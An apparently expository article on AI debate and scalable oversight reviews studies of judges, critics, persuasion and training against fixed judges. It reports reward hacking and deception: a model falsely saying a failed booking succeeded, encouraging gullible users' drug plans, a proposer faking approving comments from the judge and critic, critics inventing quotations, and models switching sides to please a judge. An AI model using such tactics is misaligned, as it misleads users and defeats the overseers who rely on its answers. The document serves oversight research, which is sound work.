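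Debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks without an information gap, results were mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering the question alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after reading a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

An opponent helped judges most when the stronger system had chosen to argue for a wrong answer. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. Because training must not reward wrong answers, debate is more promising than its average accuracy suggests.

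### More capable judges and more capable debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the capability of both the judge and the debaters. They rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater, then compared both ratings with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots.

Engels and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not change the judge's accuracy. They expected debater capability to have no effect because debate is adversarial, so whatever helps one side also helps the other. They found similar patterns on a reading test and a logic test, but on another set of reading questions, neither the judge's nor the debaters' rating changed much with capability. General capability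 is not the same as persuasiveness, but these results are closer to what Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found than to the steady rise in accuracy in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed when the supervised system's general rating is 400 points higher than the supervisor's. Debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and their three other oversight games between 9% and 14%. This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who guessed between the two sides at random would be right half the time.

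### Looking for the crux

If a weak judge gains so little from watching two experts try to win, the experts might help more by settling the question themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this on 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. For up to five turns, each model looks for the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge then reads the exchange.

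Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method. With debate they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the two experts at random. The method beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, experts and judges. Double consultancy, in which the same experts gave separate opinions, also beat debate on these questions, with judges scoring 57.0%. The debates used a single draft of each argument, so they can't show whether more persuasive debaters would have done better.

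The judge contributes very little to the 62.1% accuracy. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method is therefore about as accurate as the experts' joint opinion and slightly less accurate than always following the better expert, which would have scored 64.6%. Selecting the experts' most persuasive arguments with best-of-2 or best-of-4 changed accuracy by no more than four points, with no consistent trend.

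This arrangement works well if the experts are trying to find the truth, as the study assumes. If they had learned to agree on whatever answer the judge would like, the procedure would not reveal it. The advantage over debate also depended on how weak the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better when the experts looked for the crux, but the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate.

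### Selecting answers instead of arguments

Judge accuracy is only a proxy for what developers want from training, a system that gives better answers. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, measured the quality of the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then use the best-of-n formula to calculate how often the proposer would be right at any level of selection, with or without a critic.

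For each solution, best-of-m first favoured the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, and the average score under those critiques became the solution's value. Best-of-n then favoured the solutions with the highest values. A proposer could therefore do well only with a solution that the judge still scored highly despite those critiques.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions only by the judge's preferences raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This judge hacking appeared without any training. On visual puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so how well the judge's preferences tracked correctness depended on the task.

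Adding a critic removed the harmful effect on the programming problems, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The extra rounds also worked better than giving the proposer more room to think, except on the proofs.

Selecting the critic's best critiques added almost nothing. An ordinary critique was enough on most problems, and the study had too few problems to rule out a small benefit or harm from selection. The method scores each solution against many critiques, so even the ordinary critic benefited from averaging. A follow-up comment on the study attributes most of the benefit of extra critiques to this averaging and, in most settings, little to choosing the harshest. A training run that used one critique per solution would lose the advantage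 of averaging.

Selection improved the critic's effect on five of the ten programming problems, generally because a stronger critique included a worked counterexample. In one, the proposer gave a wrong formula for how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique identified no clear error and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. In the strongest critique, the critic used the example of a centre joined to two outer points, stated that the walk takes 4 moves where the formula gives 6, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

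The critique's figure is wrong too. The walker reaches one outer point in 1 move and then needs an average of 4 more to reach the other, so the correct average is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by trusting a mistaken calculation, and a similar mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct formula. Concrete numbers persuaded this judge, and selecting for persuasive critiques would favour such numbers whether or not they were accurate.

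### Stronger optimisation

Best-of-n can only choose among arguments a system already writes. If one argument in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge, 16 draws will include it about 0.16% of the time, so best-of-16 would almost never reveal the problem. Reinforcement learning against the judge could make the trick routine, like the appeal to authority described earlier, but best-of-n doesn't learn from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

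Arnesen and colleagues changed the debater's weights, but they trained a small model for only two rounds, and it debated versions of itself that were no better at finding unusual tricks. Most of the other debaters had already received training that encourages honesty. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that this training may make a model worse at defending false answers. If so, part of the advantage of defending the true answer would come from that training rather than from debate.

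A fall in accuracy under weak selection is a clear warning, since stronger optimisation would probably make it worse. A rise is harder to interpret, because accuracy can rise at first and then fall as selection gets stronger. Suppose a judge ranks ten answers, of which the top one is wrong, the next five are right and the last four are wrong. Answers are drawn at random with replacement, and the judge picks the highest-ranked one drawn. Accuracy is 50% with one draw and 67% with three, but falls to 35% with ten and 12% with twenty, because the top-ranked wrong answer is more likely to be drawn. An experimenter who stopped at three draws would see only the improvement.

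## What changes when the AI system is told about the judge

Best-of-n selection fits arguments to a judge after the AI system has written them. A more direct method is to describe the judge to the system and let it decide how to use the description. Researchers can then compare how the system behaves on the same question with and without the description.

### Debaters who know what the judge believes

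Carro and colleagues' study with the vindictive judge, mentioned earlier, is the closest test of this in debate. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating, and the rest were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

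Each remaining question came with a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. The model was told that its goal was to convince this judge, and it chose which of two sides to defend. In a control condition, it chose a side without any description of the judge.

All four models rarely abandoned their own beliefs without a description of the judge, but did so much more often with one, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 for each). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned their beliefs more often as consultants, while the two OpenAI models did so more often as debaters, so the prospect of facing an opponent doesn't reliably discourage this.

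Carro and colleagues describe the behaviour as sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But the models were told to win, and the easiest way to win is to pick the side the judge already favours. The experiment can't show whether they would also have changed sides if the researchers had asked only for a helpful answer. It is still relevant to oversight because training on verdicts also rewards winning.

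The harm from telling an AI system what the judge believes depends on the scheme. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for, and if it sides with the judge, it gives the user only the judge's opinion. If the experimenters assign the sides, a debater that knows the judge's beliefs can adjust its arguments but not its answer.

### Persuasiveness and argument quality

The four models also debated each other, arguing both sides of every question, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs, and consultants also won more often when defending theirs. o3 was the most persuasive overall, winning more than 70% of its debates when the two sides wrote simultaneously. But in debates where the two sides took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally persuasive when defending their own beliefs.

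Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On their definition, a system lies when it defends something it doesn't believe, even if the question has no correct answer. Another possible explanation is that a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's belief too. The judge picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, so it was probably relying heavily on its own opinion. All five models are commercial assistants with broadly similar training, and they may share many moral views.

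Another problem is that the description of the judge was false. In the debates with alternating turns and in the consultancies, a model might have written its argument to persuade a vigilante and lost because the real judge was neutral. The study therefore shows how systems respond to a description of the judge, but not how much an accurate description would help them win.

The researchers also asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments that each model had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though that side won fewer verdicts. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can in people. The ratings may also differ from the verdicts because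 GPT-5-chat judged single arguments, while Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whole exchanges. In either case, a developer who rewarded these arguments for clarity and evidence would have favoured the ones the models didn't believe.

### Using knowledge of another mind

Picking the judge's side takes little skill, but working out which facts would change a particular judge's mind is harder. The MindGames policy game described earlier tests this harder skill. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the persuader, who can't state anything false, wants the target to choose proposal A for regulating language models, but the target prefers C. The target dislikes fast development and values public trust. If it learns that A would slow development and C would speed it up, it switches to A. If it also learns that B would slow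 development and increase public trust, it chooses B instead.

OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview won 78% of games when it was shown what the target knew and valued, compared with 22% for people. Without this information, it did no better than chance and worse than people. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in roughly 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

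o3 showed the same pattern in the 2026 follow-up described earlier. Moore and colleagues also ran games in which the persuader had information about a human target, and games in which the target followed their own values instead of assigned ones. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | o3, told about the target | o3, not told | Human persuader, told | Human persuader, not told |
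|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated target | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

The information gave human persuaders no statistically significant benefit in any of these settings. o3 gained a great deal against the automated target, but its gain against people with assigned values wasn't significant. The jump from 43% to 94% was significant but came from only 41 games. It was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games, such as those where the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers.

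Choosing the right facts explains only a small part of o3's success with people. When o3 knew its target's assigned values, it won 66% of games, but the facts it stated would have persuaded the automated target in only 17%. The rest of its success may have come from rhetoric, or from people agreeing to the persuader's choice when doing so left them no worse off. People almost never chose a proposal that fit their assigned values worse than the automated target's choice would have, and 19% of the time they chose one that fit better.

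The automated target ignored rhetoric completely, but a persuader who knew which facts it lacked could easily mislead it. A judge who learns to ignore style and consider only facts could have the same weakness.

### Personal details and political opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether personal details help an AI system change people's political opinions. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

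When GPT-4 had personal details about the person it was debating, the odds that the person came to agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such details. Without the details, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the details.

The original article concluded that the details had made GPT-4 more persuasive, based on a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 conditions (p = 0.04). The *Author Correction* (2026) reported that this p-value was a calculation error. The details raised the odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (p = 0.07). The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't establish that the details were the reason.

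A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person gave for it, in the model's prompt.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations that included this information along with details such as age and party.
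- They used the same information to train a reward model, which then picked the reply most likely to persuade that person.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an opinion shift of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling them only to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalisation had roughly the same effect as one or two more claims.

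A model of people in general was sometimes more useful than information about one person. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. This best-of-n selection added 2.32 points for open models with only basic conversational training, but only 0.63 for commercial models. A debater could therefore benefit from predicting how judges usually react, even if it knows nothing about the judge it faces.

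The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the models made about 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

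The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. A judge who rewards detailed arguments could therefore encourage inaccuracy even if the AI system gains nothing from the falsehoods. An opponent in a debate could correct some of these claims, but might not have room to answer seven of them in a turn limited to 150 words.

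### Changing an opinion and winning a verdict

These studies of political persuasion are only partly relevant to oversight. On a political issue, a person's circumstances can be a good reason to choose one argument over another, because a pensioner and a student may reasonably care about different effects of a tax. But the number of primes below a trillion is the same for every judge, even though the best explanation of the answer can depend on who the judge is.

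The two kinds of study also measure success differently. The average shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' study would lower someone's support for a policy from 70 to 61.5, but they would still support it. A judge whose confidence in the answer to a factual question fell from 70% to 61.5% would likewise give the same verdict. In training, however, the reward is often the judge's stated probability, so even an extra 0.43 points would raise it. If the advantage were consistent, many rounds of training could reinforce the behavior that produces it.

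The personal details in these studies are also not the information that would help a debater most. Age and party affiliation reveal little about which step of a proof a judge will fail to check. When the persuaders in MindGames were told what the target didn't know, o3's success against the automated target rose by 59 points. So the small effect of personal details on political opinions is weak evidence that a profile of the judge's likely mistakes would be harmless.

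Political studies also can't show whether an AI system persuades people more easily of true answers than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this on questions with known answers. In one experiment, human persuaders were significantly more convincing when they argued for the truth, but language models weren't. The experiments couldn't separate the true answer from the answer the model would have given if asked neutrally.

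Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending their own beliefs, even on questions without a correct answer. If belief causes this effect, the advantage of arguing for the true answer in other debate experiments may come partly from debaters usually knowing the right answer. When the debaters are mistaken, the same effect would help the side defending the false answer.

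### Whether to hide the judge's profile

A developer who uses debate has to decide whether to tell the debaters who the judge is and what the judge believes. Leaving this information out of the prompt takes no extra work, and in Carro and colleagues' control condition it was enough to keep models mostly on the side they believed. In their 2026 experiment on factual questions, they recorded the judges' beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters, and human judges still became more accurate. Hiding the judge's beliefs matters most when the AI system chooses its own answer, because the system then can't simply pick the answer the judge already believes.

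Debaters who aren't given a profile of the judge can't fit their explanations to what the judge already knows. Suppose a case depends on eight facts, the judge doesn't know two of them, and the debater has room for four. A debater who knows which two are missing can state both and use the remaining space to explain them. One who picks four facts at random will include both only 21% of the time. The profile can also help an honest debater correct a judge's mistake. If Bob knows that the traveller thinks all passports take months, he can start with expedited service instead of the weather in Bali.

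One compromise is to tell the debaters what the judge knows but not what the judge believes about the question, though the two are hard to separate. For example, a traveller who has never heard of expedited passports probably also believes that a trip to Bali is impossible. To test whether the judge's profile is affecting answers, developers could adapt Carro and colleagues' method by giving a system the same question twice, with descriptions of judges who hold opposite beliefs. The explanations could reasonably differ, but if the system chose a different answer for each judge, it would be following the judge's beliefs.

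Even without a profile, a system may learn about the judge from the conversation. People in MindGames sometimes volunteered their values, for instance by asking which option would be best for the environment. A consultant can learn from the judge's questions, and the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment saw the judge's probabilities after every round. Salvi and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can infer personal attributes from what people write online.

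Researchers know much less about the effects of details that an AI system infers about a person than about the effects of details that people provide. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, told its models to use the details supplied and not to guess at others. It describes the effect of inferred details as an important gap in research, and cites earlier evidence that they can lead models to stereotype users. In oversight, a system that guesses wrongly about the judge could give a poor explanation. Correct guesses are also a risk, because they could help a system recognise judges who are easy to mislead.

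Developers could prevent these inferences during a debate by keeping the judge silent until the verdict, but then the judge could not ask about a missing fact or an unclear step. Debaters trained on the verdicts could still learn what this judge tends to accept.

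## What AI systems learn when trained to win a fixed judge's verdict

An AI system that knows nothing about its judge when training begins can still learn about the judge from its rewards. A fixed judge keeps making the same mistakes, so the system can find them by trial and error over many thousands of attempts. When this happens, the reward usually keeps rising while the judge's verdicts become less accurate.

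### How training finds a judge's mistakes

The numbers in this example are invented. A system starts by answering 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of ordinary wrong ones. One answer in a hundred is wrong but contains a trick that always fools the judge. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

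| Round | Right answers | Wrong answers with the trick | Average reward | Judge's agreement with the truth (MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| 40 | 47% | 53% | 0.95 | −0.24 |
| 60 | 10% | 90% | 0.99 | −0.30 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary mistakes with right answers, because the trick is too rare to matter. Once the ordinary mistakes are gone, training starts to replace right answers with the trick, because the judge accepts the trick slightly more often. A developer without an answer key would see only the average reward, which rises throughout.

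The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use to measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The researchers treat a falling MCC as reward hacking, whether the judge is accepting more wrong answers or rejecting more right ones.

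Judge accuracy would hide the problem in the example. It rises from 81% to 87% over the first five rounds because nearly all the answers are now right and the judge accepts most right answers. The MCC falls to about zero because the judge can't detect most of the few wrong answers left. Since 97% of the answers are right at that point, a low MCC means the judge has stopped being useful, but not necessarily that the answers have got worse.

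A critic could change the outcome by exposing the trick. If the judge then accepted the trick only half the time, correct answers would have the advantage and training would eliminate the trick.

### Human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern. They used RLHF to train small language models on two tasks and then asked people to check the results. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

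The researchers based the rewards on stand-ins for human judgement. For the stories, they tried one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories and another that imitated the votes of Chatbot Arena users. They had noticed that people usually write only two or three simple tests for a program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

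After training, 35 people judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
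| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The story models had invented evidence even before training, but afterwards they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less in their arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One program passed every test the raters wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the program the model wrote before training had passed 58%. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

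Later checks of the code weaken these results. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw stories cut so short that, by the critics' estimate, they lacked the answer to 86–88% of the questions. In the critics' reruns, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

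The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and showed the full text of the story to both the model and its reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, and the hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

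The original measurements still show that training a model to sound right can make people worse at judging it. But they are weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a reward model that can't see the story is an unusually poor judge.

### Users who are easy to please

One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had also helped lead a study in which the judges were the system's own users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

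In one setting, the system tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the system admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, people told the system about harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some of these users gullible and likely to reward encouragement, while the rest preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% were gullible, the system learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, including when those details didn't mention gullibility.

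Such a small group can affect training because the system can target it without lowering other users' ratings. Suppose encouragement raises a gullible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.6. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.58, while encouraging only the gullible 2% would raise it by 0.01. The system can get this gain only if it can predict how a particular user will respond. This ability comes close to the earlier definition of a model of the judge, although the system may simply have linked certain cues to certain replies.

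Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, however, the system trained with this filter stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage the trip more often, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed almost no change in most of the trained systems, and none in the system that had learned to target the 2%.

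The users were simulated, so these results can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. ICLR Blogposts agrees that training on user feedback has led systems in public use to mislead people, and doubts only that the same has been shown for paid raters. A system usually knows nothing about who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that raters tend to share. If a single LLM judges every answer, the system can also exploit mistakes specific to that judge.

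### Training with and without a critic

Both 2024 studies trained a system without an opponent. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents the hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a judge whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems on its own. The larger model's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

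In the debate version, a single network played both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. Each player's reward was its share of the judge's votes. The game was therefore constant-sum, with rewards that always added up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking length and format rules.

Without a critic, the reward rose while the judge's MCC and Alice's accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. A run rewarded using the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that run and the one without a critic.

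The two-point gain is small, and the researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important. On a task without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so couldn't stop training in time. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that the debate peak really was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

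Part of the stability could come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained Alice. Both changes could delay hacking regardless of what the critic wrote, but they are less likely to explain the higher peak. Accuracy also did not collapse after both players roughly stopped improving, about 40% of the way through training.

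Two other attempts to help the judge failed. Showing it a pair of solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary debates, training Alice with a critic that didn't train alongside her worked no better than training her without one. This differs from Arcadia Alignment's selection study, in which an ordinary critic provided nearly all the benefit. A critic that never learns might be good enough for proposals from an untrained model, but become less effective as the proposer learns new ways to mislead the judge.

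### The tactics Alice and Bob learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments that approved her own solution and appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote with more authority, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's weights didn't change, but its replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated Alice's steps instead of checking them.

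In one problem, nine letters arrive in numbered order, each going on top of a pile, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished. The problem is to find how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later in the afternoon. After her calculation, Alice wrote approving remarks under the names of Bob and the judge, including "Easy win", and the judge accepted her answer.

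The impersonation disappeared when Bob was there to object. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which convinced the judge, and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won him some votes but rarely a majority. He often conceded that Alice was right early in training but rarely did later.

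In most runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. In another version, they were to give the strongest evidence against Alice. This made little difference to his habits, because his reward was the same in both versions.

The researchers also found that success with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than success with the answer key did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could be enough for a system to learn a trick that works on almost all problems.

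### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the weakened judge, which had to answer briefly and without step-by-step reasoning. Without a critic, hacking began sooner. A critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the standard judge reached with only a critique. The standard judge had gained nothing from rebuttals in earlier trials, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

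The extra round didn't make the debaters more honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Alice replied with bold text, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without her reply. Each debater may have exposed enough of the other's bluffs to make the judge return to the calculation. The researchers don't know exactly why debate kept the judge's verdicts stable.

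Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested debates without training the debaters. In their coding and logic tasks, a critic helped only if it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position for or against the answer, and rebuttals made no difference. The two results are compatible because a judge that can't solve the problems itself is most likely to have a critic that is better at judging the answers, and because rebuttals become more valuable once training has taught the critic to bluff.

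### Instructions to mislead

The same researchers also tested whether the rewards could overcome instructions to be dishonest. They told Alice to solve each problem in private, then hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, though sometimes badly. In one solution she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

In the runs without a critic, the model took about 20% of training to learn to ignore the instruction. With or without a critic, it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as in the corresponding runs with honest instructions. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Without a critic, the model then learned to hack the judge.

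In one experiment with the weakened judge, Bob was told to argue for the wrong verdict. He invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training never corrected this. The judge believed many of his claims, which lowered its MCC, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as when Bob had honest instructions.

The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild test. Training can teach a system to ignore an instruction that lowers its reward. A system that already aimed to mislead its judge might behave well in training to avoid being changed, and this experiment can't show whether debate would correct such a system.

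### Long critiques and word limits

These results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer criticisms. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted more from the reward the further a critique or rebuttal went over. Results were similar under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

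Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training with current models will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A critic can therefore remove the proposer's opportunities for hacking while gaining opportunities of its own.

A word limit counters this weakness because a developer can enforce it without knowing which side is right. But it also shortens honest critiques. Showing that an answer is wrong may take a page of calculation, while a critic can claim "this step is unjustified" in four words. As problems become harder, the limit may harm true objections more than false ones. It also does not fix the judge's other weaknesses, such as a preference for bold text.

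### A critic that gets right answers rejected

Wells, Velja and colleagues, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both proposer and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of Qwen3-30B without this training.

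With the small judge, the proposer's accuracy rose in every version, most with rewards from the answer key, less with a critic, and least without one. With the stronger judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, the versions differed little.

In the longest debates, the small judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in emotional language. In debates with two turns each, the critic sometimes agreed with the proposal in its first turn, which left the proposer nothing to answer, and then called the proposal incorrect in its last. The stronger judge also began rejecting more correct answers, but more slowly.

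| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement at the start | Considerable | Little, apart from a limit on reasoning |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speaker | The critic, or the proposer when there was a rebuttal | The critic |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose and then held | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed stable for much longer than without a critic | Got worse as correct answers were rejected |

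Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The other team's model could already solve and judge most of the MATH questions, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). How often the proposals are right affects the critic's incentives. If 90 proposals in 100 are right, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most ten times, and has to mislead the judge to win more. If 65 are right, it can win up to 35 times honestly, so it has more to gain from learning mathematics.

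The looser limit on critiques probably contributed too, since the first team's critic also dominated when it could write at length. The two teams also used different models and training methods, and no experiment has varied these factors separately. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the prompts for training without a critic.

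### Penalties and closing statements

Wells and colleagues blame two of their rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the proposal, and the critic has the last word. They suggest imposing a large penalty whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would produce a reliable form of debate or just lead to subtler failures.

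Penalizing spurious critiques requires someone to decide which ones are spurious. If the proposer decided, it would object to every critique. If the judge decides, the critic can try to mislead the judge about that too. The penalty would work best for claims that software can check. For example, a program could detect when Bob attributes a sentence to Alice that she never wrote, much as the reading experiments verified quotations, but it couldn't determine whether "this proof is incomplete" was a fair objection.

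Simultaneous closing statements would stop the critic from replying to the proposer's final argument. They wouldn't entirely prevent the late attack, because a critic that had seemed to agree could still raise a new objection in its closing statement, and the proposer would have to guess the objection in order to answer it. Banning new objections in closing statements would prevent the attack more directly, but the judge would have to enforce the ban.

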